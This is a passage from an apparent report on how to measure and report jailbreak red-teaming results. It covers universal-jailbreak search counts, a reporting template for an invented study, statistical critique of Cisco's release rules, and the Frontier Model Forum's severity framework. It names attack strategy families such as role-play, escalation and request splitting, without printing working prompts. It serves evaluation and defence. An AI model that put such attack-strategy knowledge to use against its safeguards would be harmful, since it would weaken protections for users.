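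When a search finds no jailbreaks, the right way to report the result is to state a lower limit, as FAR.AI does on its leaderboard. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes running 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four models to look for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a risk domain. FAR.AI found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it reports a cost above $14,200 "and rising" for those models, compared with roughly $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

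If none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and this limit applies only to attacks assembled in the same random way. On Gemini, random search found 18 universal jailbreaks, and 500 expert-guided attacks found the other 231. If each attack counted at most once, the success rates were 1.8% and 46%. An upper limit calculated from the random attacks would have been far below the success rate of the expert-guided ones.

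### A reporting table

The table below can serve as a template. It describes the invented study of 200 requests, and its last column shows whether omitting an entry would prevent comparison with another study.

| Entry | Invented study | If missing |
|---|---|---|
| Target and date | Model X, version 2.1, through the provider's API, 3–7 November 2026 | Blocks |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0, reasoning on, no system prompt, provider's filter on; attacker is model Y | Blocks |
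| Requests | 200 published requests about fraud and malware; 1% succeed undisguised | Blocks |
| Trial unit | Single-turn: one message and reply. Multi-turn: one conversation | Blocks |
| Budget | Single-turn: 1 query. Multi-turn: up to 5 turns, no retries or restarts | Blocks |
| Aggregation | One attempt per request; in conversations, success at any turn | Blocks |
| Judge and error rates | Model Z, reading the whole attempt. Single-turn: TPR 0.90, FPR 0.05. Multi-turn: TPR 0.88, FPR 0.06. Corrected rates: 17.6% and 31.7% | Blocks |
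| Intervals | 20% ± 5.5; 32% ± 6.5; paired difference 12 ± 6.3 points, all before correction | Does not block if the counts for each request are available |
| Success by turn | Turns 1 to 5: 10%, 17%, 24%, 29%, 32% | Blocks only if the other study has a different turn limit |
| Results by strategy | 40 requests each: escalation 45%, role-play 35%, splitting 30%, reframing 27.5%, ambiguity 22.5% | Does not block if both studies used the same mix |

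"Blocks" means that if the entry is missing, a reader can't tell whether the two rates measure the same thing, and no statistical correction will settle it. Even when both studies report the entry, their rates may not be comparable, as when one study has a budget of five queries and the other has sixty. Missing error rates for the judge block a comparison for a different reason, because the gap between two systems could then come entirely from the judge.

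The intervals in the table account only for uncertainty from the choice of requests and the randomness in the attempts. An interval for the corrected rates would also have to account for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. The tester can include this by resampling the human-labelled replies along with the requests.

By this standard, Cisco's report on commercial models has gaps in three of the blocking entries. It gives no turn limit or judge error rates, and its description of the trial unit can be read two ways. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* states the unit with its rates for chemical and biological misuse, which it describes as the "chance of a break within one attempt". In November 2026 it listed 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon on the chemical test. But that label covers both single-turn and multi-turn attacks, so readers still need to know the proportion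 of each and how long a multi-turn attempt can run.

### Cisco's three release rules

Conley and Chang propose three rules for organisations that deploy models.

#### Publish the rate for each strategy

Their first rule is to report the attack success rate for each of the five strategy families with every release. Separate rates would show when a model resists most strategies but is vulnerable to role-play, which an overall rate can hide. The rule needs larger samples than Cisco's. With about 93 multi-turn attacks per strategy and model, a rate of 25% has a margin of almost ±9 points, and the difference between two such rates has a margin of about ±12 points (calculated here, assuming independent attacks). Many differences between strategies within a model would be smaller than 12 points.

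#### Hold a release if a known weakness gets worse

The next rule covers the three single-turn procedures and three content types with the highest success rates, such as impersonation and hate speech. If the rate for any of the six rises by more than 3 percentage points between releases, the organisation holds the new release for review. This could catch an update that weakens one defence but leaves the overall rate almost unchanged.

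Conley and Chang chose a 3-point threshold because it exceeds the widest single-turn margin in their data, ±2.11 points for Nova Lite. That margin applies to one rate based on all 2,006 prompts. The margin for a change between two such rates is ±2.98 points, just under the threshold. The rate for a single procedure is much noisier because it is based on far fewer prompts.

If each release is tested on 100 independent prompts per slice and the true rate stays at 30%, chance alone would raise a slice's measured rate by more than 3 points about 30% of the time. If the six slices were independent of one another, nearly nine in ten unchanged models would trigger a review. With a true rate of 30%, a 3-point change exceeds the usual 95% margin of error only with about 1,800 prompts per slice. Running the same prompts on both releases and using a paired test would reduce the number needed, and so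 would a wider threshold for smaller slices.

This rule also can't detect a new weakness outside the six slices or a decline that appears only in multi-turn conversations. A model with very poor rates would still pass if those rates did not change.

#### Review a gap of more than 15 points

Under the last rule, a person reviews any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 percentage points in either direction. The rule flags eight of the 15 models Cisco tested, including all three Nova models, whose rates were lower in the multi-turn tests. A buyer who saw only one of the two rates for any of these eight models could be badly misled.

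The rule would miss a model that fails 60% of the time in both tests, since its gap is zero. It also depends on a sharp threshold, for which Conley and Chang give no statistical basis. The rule flags GPT-5.2, which has a gap of 18.8 points (interval about 15 to 23), but not Claude Opus 4.6, which has a gap of 12.6 points (interval about 9 to 16). Allowing for clustering would widen both intervals.

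A more basic problem is that Cisco's single-turn and multi-turn tests don't match, so a gap between their success rates can come from the requests, the judge or the number of attempts as well as from the conversation. Even a gap many times its margin of error can therefore have no clear meaning. A small gap isn't reassuring either, because easier requests in one test could offset a real weakness in the other.

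The rule is still useful as a reason to investigate. The reviewer should first check whether the tests used the same requests, trial units and judges. If they didn't, she can sample the multi-turn requests, send each one repeatedly as a single message, using the same total number of queries as the multi-turn test, and have one judge score all the responses. If the gap largely disappears, the original tests probably differed in something other than the conversation.

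### A rate does not measure severity

Even a precise, well-documented success rate doesn't measure how much harm the successful attacks could do. Two models may each fail on 10% of requests, but one may produce insults while the other produces working malware. Testing more requests would narrow the intervals around both rates but wouldn't show this difference.

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) recommends scoring the user's request and the model's response separately, and using both scores to judge how serious a finding is. When Scale AI tested 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse, the top open-weight model produced violations on 44% of them, and the two best commercial models each did so on under 1%. The separate scores are needed because the 44% would be the same whether the violations were trivial or dangerous.

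Kumari reports Microsoft's view that the severity of an incident depends on its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, as well as on the jailbreak technique. A reply that is harmless in a chat window could do damage if it came from an agent with access to a company's systems.

#### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. The framework rates jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares it to CVSS, the standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities, and describes four components, each scored from 0 to 3.

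| Component | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No help beyond what existing models and tools already offer | Help comparable to that from a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works without redesign for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can use it to automate an attack with little effort |
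| Ease of discovery | Requires heavy spending, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

Capability gain and scope make up the severity category, and the two "ease" components make up likelihood. The framework adds the scores from the two categories to give a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts the most, setting both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. A jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic might rate low even if it works every time, because attackers can already buy that service on the black market. One that rarely works could rate high if it gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere, though its low success rate might count against it under ease of deployment.

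The framework is used to rate a jailbreak technique, while an attack success rate describes a set of attempts. A tester could report each technique's success rate alongside its framework rating. In the invented study, this would work only for the malware requests, since the framework doesn't cover fraud.

Ratings from different years may not be comparable. The baseline for capability gain is whatever existing tools can do, so a jailbreak that scores 3 today could score 0 in 2028 without any change to the jailbreak or the model. A score of 0 also doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless. According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum wants developers to handle these jailbreaks through their usual policies and ordinary cybersecurity ratings.

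Anthropic published an early draft of its own severity framework in July 2026, when it redeployed Claude Fable 5. Tom's Hardware found the Forum's framework strikingly similar but had no confirmation that Anthropic helped write it. The Forum is inviting comments until December 21, 2026, and plans to try the framework on different jailbreaks. It advises against relying on the ratings in the meantime.
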